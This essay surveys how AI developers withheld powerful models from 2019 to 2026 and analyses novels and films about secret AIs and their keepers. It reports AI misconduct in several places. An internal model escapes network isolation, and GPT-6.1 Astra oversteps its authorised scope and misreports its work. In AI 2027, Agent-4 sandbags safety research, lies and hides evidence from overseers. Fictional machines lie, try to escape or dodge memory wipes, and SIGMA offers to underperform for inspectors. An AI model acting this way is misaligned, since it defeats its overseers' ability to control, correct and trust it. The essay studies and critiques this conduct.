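# Withholding powerful AI from the public: secrecy, concentrated power and the ethics of non-release

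## What it means to withhold an AI capability, and when it has been done

Withholding an AI capability, also called non-release, means having a working system and deciding not to let the public use it, either temporarily or permanently. The company that built the system usually makes this decision. It matters most for a frontier model, which is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The company can offer such a model to everyone, give it to a chosen few, use it only internally, or hide that it exists. The few people or organisations that control a withheld capability and decide how to use it are called its keepers.

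Novelists and philosophers considered whether to withhold powerful capabilities well before any AI company faced the choice. In 2019 OpenAI, the American company that later built ChatGPT, made an early and much-discussed attempt to withhold a program that wrote passable paragraphs. The practice grew in 2026, when OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and Google each kept one of their strongest models from the public. Some people see this as ordinary prudence, while others think a handful of companies are keeping power for themselves. They disagree partly because the word "withholding" covers several quite different acts.

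### Models, weights and access

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets the weights. They are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

A company can let people use a model without giving them its files. Under hosted access, the model runs on machines the company controls or rents, and people use it through a website or connect other software to it through a programming interface (API). The company sees the requests and can block some of them, close accounts, or switch the model off for everyone. With open weights, anyone can download the model's files and run them. The company cannot recall those copies, and they do not include the filters it built around its own service.

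DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open weights, wrote this difference into a policy on 3 December 2026. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek will approve hosted use and download separately, so a model may pass for use on the company's servers and still fail for download. Before releasing any weights, the company intends to test the model without the protections of its hosted service, because anyone who downloads the weights could run it in roughly that condition. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the AI. If DeepSeek cannot show a margin of safety, it may keep the weights to itself, though it has not yet done so for any particular model.

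### Who may use it, who may know of it, who decides

Whether a model is hosted or downloadable affects who can use it and who can monitor that use. A company can separately choose to disclose that the model exists, how well it performs, how the company built it, or what the company has learned by using it, and can reveal any one of these while withholding the others. The developer may decide alone whether to release the model and to whom, or a government may approve the users or block the release altogether.

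The common practices fall in different places on these scales.

| Practice | Who may use the capability | Who may know of it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone, by download or through an account open to all | Everyone knows it exists; the design may stay secret | The developer, who gives up most control if it opens the weights |
| Staged release (in steps, by model size or group of users, with time to watch for harm) | A widening circle, or everyone, starting with weaker versions | Everyone, usually including the plan for later steps | The developer, who can stop between steps |
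| Gated access (on the developer's servers, for approved users only) | The approved users | Usually everyone knows it exists | The developer, sometimes with a government |
| Internal deployment (use inside the company that built the model) | The developer's own staff | Anyone from the whole public to nobody outside | The developer |
| Secrecy of existence (hiding that there is such a capability) | The keepers | The keepers and those they tell | The keepers, with no informed outsider to object |

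Real cases mix these forms of withholding. A company may run a model internally for months, open it to approved users, and then release a weaker version to everyone. Internal deployment and secrecy of existence are easy to confuse because both leave the public without the model, but when a company announces a model it keeps internal, people can at least debate it. Secrecy also distorts the historical record. The cases below are known because somebody announced them or talked to a reporter, so they exclude any model whose existence was successfully kept secret.

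### GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, which could continue an opening line for a page or more. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI published its results and the smallest of the model's four versions, but withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code. It said it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake posts, and write spam and phishing messages (which trick the recipient into giving away passwords or money). It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. It expected that some researchers could build the same thing themselves, and hoped mainly to limit how many would do so at first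 and to give the field time to discuss the issue.

According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release. It released the second size, with 355 million parameters, and shared the two larger ones with selected partners in AI and security research. It released the third size, with 774 million, in August and the full model in November. (OpenAI's earlier posts give slightly different parameter counts for the same models.) The public waited about nine months for the full model, and for much of that time outside groups were studying it under agreement with OpenAI.

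By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Each of these models was a substitute for GPT-2, with comparable capability. Several of the groups also showed restraint. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington both adopted staged release. Nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size.

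Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. The small gain between the two largest models made OpenAI more inclined to release the full one. Another partner, a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda by doing so itself for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which would still let a lot through given the volume of text online. In August the company had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

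OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Because the smaller versions had been public for months, the finding is some evidence that their release did little damage. It cannot show whether the full model would have done damage if released in February, or whether the delay prevented any.

OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4, a much stronger model, which it opened to paying customers in March 2023 while keeping the design secret. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, and the data and method used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons and set no date for telling the public more. An outsider cannot easily tell how much each reason mattered, since keeping a design secret protects a company's lead whether or not it protects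 anyone else.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason was again the risk of misuse, but this time the risk was more specific. Anthropic judged that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already used it to find thousands of serious ones.

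Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme of the same name, which gives selected organisations, rather than the public, access to the model so that they can find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers have comparable tools. A period in which chosen defenders use a model before any wider release is a defender-first window. Eleven launch partners joined Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

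Anthropic was much more open with information about the model than with the model itself. It published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and its developer's safety tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a model card for a model it was not offering commercially. Anthropic was more guarded about the software flaws, describing some that software makers had already repaired. For many of the rest, it published only cryptographic hashes, short strings computed from a document that reveal nothing of its contents but let anyone check, once the document is published, that nobody has altered it since. Anthropic planned to publish the details of each flaw after it was repaired.

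Anthropic gave no end date. It made wider release conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try these first on a less risky model. Six months later, on 6 October 2026, access was still restricted, but security professionals could now apply for one of three tiers of access to Anthropic's strongest models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. Existing Glasswing members were to move into one of the tiers.

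### OpenAI's restricted variants

On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction by limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of the publicly available GPT-5.4, to approved users. OpenAI had trained the variant to refuse fewer security requests and to help with specialised tasks, such as analysing a compiled program for weaknesses without its source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that a more permissive model should be deployed with tighter restrictions.

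OpenAI gave access to the variant through a programme it had started in February. Applicants had to prove their identity, and those willing to authenticate themselves further as defenders could request the higher tiers, where the variant was available. OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it first gave the variant to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It gave no date for opening the variant to everyone. On 7 May OpenAI put a successor into limited preview, announced in its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). It also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research.

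Both companies ran gated access but chose their users differently. Anthropic largely picked organisations, though maintainers of open-source software could apply. OpenAI said it wanted clear criteria and automated checks instead of case-by-case decisions about who may defend themselves.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the company's first commercially available model at that level, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude*. Anthropic had added safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, and restricted a companion model, Claude Mythos 5, to selected organisations.

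Three days later, on the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers.

Most of what outsiders know about the reason for the order comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the order gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had watched a demonstration and said that the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Commerce Secretary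 Howard Lutnick wrote on 30 June that his department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who are not supposed to have them.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted American organisations.

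On 26 June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. The stated reason was a cybersecurity review. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) connects this limit to an executive order that President Trump had signed earlier in June, which set up a framework for officials to examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. Participation was nominally voluntary, and the framework was still unfinished. OpenAI expected to open the model more widely within weeks and said that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Both developers wanted to release more than the government allowed, the opposite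 of the situation in April.

### September to December 2026

KBC reports that in September OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which specialises in complex reasoning and in carrying out tasks on its own. On 28 September the company announced that it was withholding the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public, and gave no release date. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope that a user had authorised, or for telling the user accurately what work it had done. Jain said that a model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors in that respect, but that persistence can also lead a model to do things it doesn't have permission to do.

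GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were withheld because of what a user might do with them, whereas OpenAI worried about what GPT-6.1 Astra might do while working for a well-meaning user. Choosing trustworthy customers addresses the first concern but does much less about the second. According to KBC, Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but applies an extremely high bar when it ships them to users.

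Google followed on 30 September. It withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now" on safety grounds and gave only a limited group access, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Some of the restrictions that autumn applied inside the companies. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past the barriers meant to isolate it from outside networks. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 November. The article also cites a 24 November Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep their strongest future models for internal use.

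At the end of November Anthropic published a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some encryption and said that it had found the attack using versions of Claude not released to the public, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. On 2 December the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had privately told the government of weaknesses in encryption systems now in use. An American official said that these were different from what Anthropic had published but would not say which companies had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but still urged the operators of sensitive networks to change their encryption at once. Matthew Prince, who runs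 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been in a briefing and that it was "a big deal", but said "we can't give you all the details yet".

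## Fiction about a hidden AI and its keepers

Fiction writers have imagined in detail an AI whose keepers hide it for years, something no known case can show. In each of the five stories below, a small group has an AI far more capable than anything the public knows of, and most of the keepers believe they are doing good. The plots differ in what the keepers do with the AI and in who could stop them.

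### "The Tale of the Omega Team"

Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the short story "The Tale of the Omega Team". The magazine Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017).

The Omegas, a team inside a large technology company, have nearly built a general AI, though most of their colleagues take them for dreamers who are decades away from one. Their system, Prometheus, is still poor at many things people do easily, but it is very good at programming AI systems, and one Friday morning the team sets it to redesign itself. By nightfall it is good enough to earn money. The company's chief executive, who picked the team, has told them the project must stay secret because powerful governments would do almost anything to shut it down or steal the code. The Omegas also believe that if they don't build a general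 AI first, someone less idealistic will.

The Omegas start with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people earn small sums for short tasks such as transcribing a recording. Prometheus writes simple programs that do the tasks, and the Omegas run them on rented computers through thousands of accounts under invented names. Every dollar they spend on computing brings in more than two, and their money doubles every eight hours. They limit their earnings to about $1 million a day to avoid attracting attention.

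The Omegas choose films over computer games because nobody has to run a film as a program. Games would earn far more, but customers would be running code that Prometheus wrote, and the team's security specialist warns that Prometheus could use it to escape. The Omegas' media company claims to buy its cartoons from independent producers in places few journalists will visit, such as Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk. Within three months the company takes in over $100 million a day.

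The Omegas use that money to hire scientists and engineers in several countries, and give them research reports by Prometheus while pretending that each report comes from colleagues at another site. New companies begin to sell remarkable batteries, solar panels and medicines. Lawyers hide that the companies all have the same owner. The companies spend much of their profit on community jobs, often for people they have put out of work, and on donations to local politicians.

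The Omegas next launch free news channels without advertising, whose reporting is better than anyone else's. In a divided country they run one channel for each side, and the channels appear to have different owners. Their internal slogan is "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." About two years after the launch, when the public trusts the channels, the Omegas begin to use them for persuasion. They promote democracy, free trade, open borders, and cuts to taxes, social services and armies, to weaken every existing centre of power. Prometheus selects the candidates, who win by landslides. A charitable alliance of companies gradually takes over the work of governments, and the few dictators who resist it fall in carefully arranged coups or uprisings.

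People agree to what they are getting at nearly every step. Viewers pay 49 cents an episode, displaced workers accept the new jobs, citizens vote, and most tell pollsters that their lives are improving. Tegmark writes that the poorest half of humanity had been earning about 4% of the world's income, so the Omegas could win their loyalty with a modest share of the profits.

This is hard to call consent to being ruled by the Omegas. People can only agree to something as they understand it, and the public did not know most of what mattered. A viewer who chose one news channel over its rival did not know that both had the same owner. A voter did not know that an AI had picked the candidate and designed the films that changed her mind. If the Omegas had told them, people might well have accepted the medicines and the community jobs, and perhaps even a larger role for the alliance. But nobody asked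 them while they could still refuse. If the Omegas confessed at the end and held a referendum, voters would learn about it from channels the Omegas own, after years of persuasion by Prometheus.

The Omegas' fear of governments gives them a reason to hide Prometheus at first, but it doesn't explain why they must also hide who owns the news.

The Omegas take many precautions against Prometheus. They keep it off the internet, limit what goes in and out of its programs, and wipe the programs' memory after each task. Nothing comparable limits the Omegas themselves, who worry mainly about getting caught. A study guide, SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, describes them as idealists whose main objective is to do as much good as possible. That may be so, but the only evidence is the chief executive's choice of recruits and the team's opinion of itself. Tegmark ends the tale once the Omegas have won. He asks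 what their plan actually was and leaves the judgement to the reader.

### *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*

In Robert Heinlein's 1966 novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, the keepers find the AI already running the colony where they live, rather than building it themselves. The Moon in 2075 is a penal colony where convicts and their descendants grow grain underground for Earth, at prices set by the Lunar Authority, which governs on Earth's behalf. The Authority's central computer runs the telephones, the payroll, much of the air supply and the catapult that throws the grain to Earth. Engineers kept adding hardware to it, and at some point it became conscious. Only Mannie O'Kelly-Davis, a freelance repairman, has noticed. He names it Mike, enjoys its company and keeps its consciousness secret.

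Mannie then meets Wyoming Knott, a political agitator, and Bernardo de la Paz, an elderly professor in exile, and introduces them to Mike. Mike calculates that if the grain shipments continue, the Moon will have food riots in about seven years and cannibalism soon after. He puts the chance of a successful revolution at one in seven. The three humans decide to try, with Mike as the fourth conspirator.

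The conspirators now have a secret member who can listen to every telephone call on the Moon. The Authority keeps its confidential files on Mike, including those of its security service, so the conspirators know who is informing on them. Mike gives them lines that nobody can tap, and passes messages between cells so small that an ordinary member can betray only a few others. He also steals money from the Authority and hides the thefts in its accounts. Heinlein's conspirators use some of this money for a front company that builds a second catapult, whereas the Omegas make their money by selling people things they want.

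Mike also invents a leader for the revolution, Adam Selene, the movement's chairman. Mike generates Selene's voice on the telephone and later his face on the screen, and the colonists come to admire him. After soldiers from Earth invade and lose, the conspirators spread the story that Selene died in the fighting, so he never has to appear in person.

Heinlein's conspirators have good reasons to deceive the Authority. The colonists never elected it, famine is coming, and it would presumably disconnect Mike or turn him against the rebels if it knew what he was. These reasons justify deceiving the Authority, but the conspirators also deceive the people they are trying to free. A colonist who joins the movement cannot know that its chairman does not exist, or that Mike, its best-informed member, put the odds at six to one against success. Three people and a computer decide for all the colonists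 to risk a war, which endangers every one of them because they live in sealed tunnels that a bomb can open to the vacuum.

The professor calls himself a rational anarchist, by which he means that only individuals are morally responsible for anything, and that no one can pass the blame to a state or a committee. This view demands a lot of the person who holds it but doesn't protect anyone else, because he alone judges whether he has met his own standard. He treats the colony's new congress as a way to keep talkative people busy while the conspirators make the decisions.

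Affection keeps Mike and his friends in check. Mike could ruin his friends at any moment but never does. He is lonely, and early in the book he issues an absurdly large pay cheque as a joke. Mannie has to teach him which jokes are funny. Mike joins the revolution largely because it is interesting and his friends are in it.

The Moon wins by catapulting rocks at Earth. The rebels announce their targets, which are mostly empty land, though some people die because they go to watch. Mannie, the narrator, doesn't regret the lies, but he grieves for Mike, who never speaks again after the last attack, though the computer goes on working as an ordinary machine. The professor dies at the moment of victory, and the new government begins to pass the kind of regulations he hated. Heinlein plainly sympathizes with the conspirators, but the ending lets him avoid a hard question. If Mike had survived, three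 people, and then two after the professor's death, would have had a secret way to listen to every citizen and invent any politician they liked, and the country would no longer have had an enemy to justify it.

### *Person of Interest*

Jonathan Nolan's American television series *Person of Interest* (CBS, 2011–2016) is about a keeper who has this worry. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the software billionaire Harold Finch builds the Machine, a system for the US government that watches cameras, telephone calls and emails and predicts planned killings.

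Finch fears what officials would do with the AI, so he seals it. Nobody can search it or ask it questions, so an official can't use it to learn about a journalist or a political rival. It gives out only the Social Security number of someone who will be involved in a killing, without revealing whether that person is the victim or the killer. Human investigators have to find out the rest.

The Machine predicts ordinary murders as well as terrorist attacks, but the government wants only the attacks, which it calls "relevant". Finch agrees at first and programs the Machine to erase the "irrelevant" numbers every night, although each one may belong to a person who is about to die. His business partner, Nathan Ingram, cannot accept this and secretly builds a way to receive the numbers so he can try to save people himself. Officials who want to keep the Machine secret have Ingram killed in a bombing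 that also injures Finch. Finch starts acting on the irrelevant numbers only after Ingram's death, with the help of John Reese, a former CIA officer.

The hero of the series once let people die to keep his system secret and limited, and he comes to think he was wrong. His small remedy is to have a few people in New York follow strangers, often without knowing whether to protect or stop them. The system that could warn everyone stays hidden, and the people who are saved seldom learn how their rescuers knew about the danger.

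The seal also restrains the government less than Finch hoped, because it limits what the Machine reveals but gives him no control over how officials use that information or protect the secret. Officials can't browse the Machine's data, but they can send agents to kill the people whose numbers they receive, and the agents do not know where the information comes from. Officials also kill several people for knowing too much about the programme.

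He had also destroyed dozens of earlier versions of the Machine, some of which lied to him or tried to escape, and made the final one delete its memories every day. The Machine gets around this by using a false name to found a company whose clerks type its memories back in from printed pages.

A rival system, Samaritan, operates without Finch's limits. One of his former classmates designed it for a competing government project, and John Greer, who runs a private intelligence company, obtains it. Samaritan answers its operators' questions, chooses its own targets and soon gives the orders. Greer is content to serve it because he wants it to rule. Samaritan interferes in an election for governor, and in one episode it stops almost all crime in New York for a day and then lets the city fall into disorder to demonstrate its power.

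Finch had a chance to prevent this. In the third season the Machine gives his team the number of a congressman whose support will open the government's surveillance feeds to Samaritan, and the team realises that the Machine may want them to kill him. Finch refuses to be part of a murder, and they let the man live. Greer then engineers an attack that persuades officials to switch Samaritan on, and many people die as a result. Other characters argue that Finch has crippled the Machine out of fear and left the world with a worse one, and nothing in the series quite refutes them. In the final season Finch releases a virus that destroys Samaritan. He expects it to destroy the Machine too, but a copy survives. The series presents his scruples as admirable and shows the harm they lead to, but the public never gets a say in whether either system should exist.

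### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its story as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who turned the team's material into a readable narrative. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

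The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads its rivals by three to nine months and builds AIs mainly to speed up its own AI research. It sells its early models. In January 2027 it has Agent-2, which lets the company improve its methods three times as fast. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and survive on its own if it escaped. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants Agent-2 for its own research.

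In a note, *AI 2027* explains what is wrong with the reasoning of OpenBrain, its fictional AI company. Safety researchers had worried about AIs that speed up AI research because a company using one internally might advance too fast for people to supervise. OpenBrain cites the same ability as a reason not to inform the public. Unlike Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, OpenBrain withholds the facts about its model as well as the model itself.

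Only 200 OpenBrain employees, 50 American officials and a number of Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. In February China steals the weights in under two hours, by taking about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers. The rival that most worries the White House therefore has the model almost immediately, while everybody else is still kept from knowing what it can do. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British see nothing. The company sidelines or dismisses some employees sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they might talk. In July it finally releases a smaller, weaker version of the model it uses internally.

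By September the internal model is Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, which together make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its developers did not intend. Its predecessor notices that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, which suggests that it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Researchers write a memo, and in October somebody leaks it to the New York Times, which is how the public first hears of Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas, allied governments realise that the United States has been showing them obsolete models, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

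*AI 2027* has two endings from this point. In the first, called "race", the committee lets the work continue because China is two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's purposes. Agent-5 learns what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure that none appears. The committee is delighted with the results. By the end of 2027 humans have probably lost their last chance to keep control, though life keeps improving for some time. In 2030 an AI descended from the American and Chinese systems kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

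In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. These researchers, whom secrecy had kept out, question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models whose reasoning people can read.

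The slowdown then creates a different problem by concentrating power. To protect the American lead, the President closes the AI projects of five rival companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. A committee of perhaps ten to twenty people now controls it. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world, and could try to do it by secretly training the AIs to be loyal to them.

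*AI 2027* gives unusually specific reasons why no committee member uses the AI to seize power. Some members have scruples. Others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The new models' reasoning is readable, so a secret loyalty would be hard to hide. The committee also agrees that every member may read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so no member can privately ask it for help in plotting against the rest. In the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal access to the AI's advice, partly out of principle and partly because some members might otherwise go to the press.

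None of this gives the public control. When voters at town halls ask the Vice President, who is running for president, who controls the AIs, he answers vaguely about a group of experts. "AI 2027" concludes that the committee must eventually either give up its power or use it to end democracy, and treats both outcomes as plausible. It also says the struggle would probably be over by 2028, before outsiders knew about it.

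They do not recommend either ending, and they call the technical assumptions behind the slowdown optimistic. In July 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only one month behind, because the real companies looked much closer together at the start of 2026 than the original story had assumed.

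### *The Policy*

In the stories so far, the keepers decide who gets the AI's help, but in *The Policy* (2024), a novel by the computer scientist Alex Towell, the AI itself refuses to give it.

Five researchers at Berkeley, led by Eleanor Vasquez, keep an AI called SIGMA in a sealed laboratory. On the eighteenth day it works out that it is being experimented on. Officials from DARPA, the American military research agency that funds the project, are due that morning. Eleanor shows them a harmless demonstration and hides the rest, because she expects the military to classify the project if it learns the truth. One colleague objects that they are lying by omission. Eleanor asks SIGMA whether it understands what they are doing. It approves of the strategy and offers to perform below its ability during the visit. She can't tell whether it is being helpful or practising deception, and she does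 not answer.

Later, one researcher's mother is dying of pancreatic cancer. In *The Policy*, his own account of the book, Towell writes that SIGMA "refuses to intervene" and she dies on day 112. He never resolves SIGMA's motives. It may be kind in a way that considers more than one patient, or it may only have learned to appear kind, and the researchers can interpret about 3% of its reasoning. Towell says in *Story Feedback Request* that he wrote a version of the story with GPT-4.

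SIGMA's refusal complicates the usual complaint that keepers withhold a cure. A researcher whose mother is dying has every reason to share what SIGMA can do, but being one of its keepers doesn't help him. The team also can't explain the refusal to anyone else who might have a claim on SIGMA's help, because they don't understand it and have hidden how capable SIGMA is.

### What each plot has to assume

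Each of these plots depends on whether the AI does what its keepers want. Tegmark makes Prometheus an obedient adviser, at least for the length of the tale. Mike is loyal because he likes Mannie, and the Machine has absorbed some of Finch's conscience, after Finch discarded dozens of versions that had not. If any of the three had behaved like Agent-4, its keepers' good intentions would have made little difference. The slowdown in *AI 2027* requires researchers to correct such behavior within a few months, and *AI 2027* singles out this assumption as optimistic. Towell makes no such assumption, and his researchers never find out whether they are good keepers.

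The keepers also need time without a rival. The Omegas get years of it, which lets them be patient and mostly gentle. Nobody else comes close to building another Prometheus, no member of the team talks, and none of their thousands of employees works out who owns the business. OpenBrain's competitors are only months or weeks behind, and the fear of losing to China is the argument for nearly every risk it takes. Finch can keep the Machine sealed and limited until Samaritan appears. Readers who prefer the Omegas to OpenBrain's executives may be responding more to the lead Tegmark gave the Omegas than to their characters.

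Power might also change the keepers, or attract worse ones. Heinlein avoids the problem by silencing Mike once the war is over, and Tegmark ends his story at the moment of victory. *Person of Interest* relies on Finch's personality, which works as long as he controls the only such machine. Only the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has rules, such as shared logs and a requirement that the whole committee approve any change to the AI's instructions, that could restrain people who are not especially good. Even then, *AI 2027* says the outcome depends partly on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles".

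Outsiders have very little influence in any of these stories. The voters in Tegmark's tale and the colonists in Heinlein's novel never learn enough to object. In *AI 2027*, the public learns through the leak, and its anger helps bring about the slowdown. But the same leak and anger also come before the race ending, in which the committee carries on.

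## Fiction about withheld discoveries

Writers were judging people who keep inventions secret long before computers existed. Francis Bacon admired such people in the 1620s. Three nuclear-age writers were less comfortable with them. Isaac Asimov wrote about officials who have a good reason for their secret but fail to keep it, Friedrich Dürrenmatt about a scientist who tries to hide his work by himself, and Vernor Vinge about secret-keepers who end war and then refuse to give up control.

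### *New Atlantis*

Bacon, an English philosopher and former Lord Chancellor, left *New Atlantis* unfinished when he died in 1626. His chaplain, William Rawley, published it at the back of a book on natural history. In the story, sailors bound from Peru to China lose their way and land on Bensalem, an island unknown to Europeans. The islanders know a great deal about Europe because twelve fellows of their research college, Salomon's House, travel abroad under false nationalities and bring back books and reports of experiments.

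In Bacon's *New Atlantis*, one of the heads of a scientific college describes its work to the narrator. The fellows have towers half a mile high, a water that prolongs life, boats that travel under the sea, some means of flight, and cannons stronger than any in Europe. He mentions almost in passing that they meet to decide which discoveries to publish, and that all of them swear to conceal the rest. He says of these secrets that "some of those we do reveal sometimes to the State, and some not". The offices he lists add up to 36 fellows, who therefore know things that their own government does not.

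In Bacon's *New Atlantis*, the speaker says only that the fellows hide what they "think fit to keep secret". A sympathetic essay, *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, makes the reasonable guess that they weigh the consequences of each invention and hold back whatever might harm mankind. Danger may not be the test, though, since the college honours the inventor of gunpowder with a statue. The political theorist Jerry Weinberger was more suspicious in *Science and Rule in Bacon's Utopia* (1976), where he read the tale as a work about who governs once scientists have such powers.

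According to Rawley's preface, Bacon also meant to draw up laws for an ideal state, which might have answered that question, but he put them aside to collect material for his natural history. Without those laws, the fellows are accountable only to one another, much like Tegmark's Omegas.

The fellows do share some of what they know. They tour the cities to publish useful inventions, warn people of coming plagues, famines and earthquakes, and advise them how to prepare. The college also fines any fellow who makes a natural effect look like a miracle. At the end, the speaker lets the narrator publish his account for the good of other nations. Europeans may therefore learn that the college exists and roughly what it can do, but they don't get its cannons. According to Oxford's Museum of the History of Science, Samuel Hartlib and his circle were among those who tried to create something like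 the college in seventeenth-century England.

### "The Dead Past"

Asimov's "The Dead Past" (Astounding Science Fiction, April 1956) is set in a future where a world government pays for research and decides who may study what. A scholar who works outside his approved field commits "intellectual anarchy" and may lose his grant. The government also controls the chronoscope, a machine for viewing the past.

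Arnold Potterley, a historian, has been asking to use the chronoscope for two years. He wants to show that the Carthaginians did not burn their children as sacrifices. Thaddeus Araman, the official in charge, politely tells him there is a long waiting list. Potterley doesn't believe the list exists. A monthly bulletin reports what the chronoscope has revealed about ancient times, but the items are trivial. He wrote to the scholars most likely to have requested them and found that none had ever used the machine.

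He takes his suspicions to Jonas Foster, a young physicist. Foster realises that his old university never taught neutrinics, the physics behind the chronoscope, and he can't remember seeing a book on it. The original machine took its inventor twenty years and supposedly fills a five-storey building. Foster uses an idea from his own specialty to build a version that people could make in a home workshop. It can't see back much more than a century, so it is useless for studying Carthage, and the bulletin is a hoax.

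Potterley then turns against the project. His daughter died in a fire at age three, and he fears that his wife would watch the child die over and over, and might learn that his cigarette started the fire. He reports Foster to Araman, who threatens to jail Foster without a trial. Foster refuses to keep quiet.

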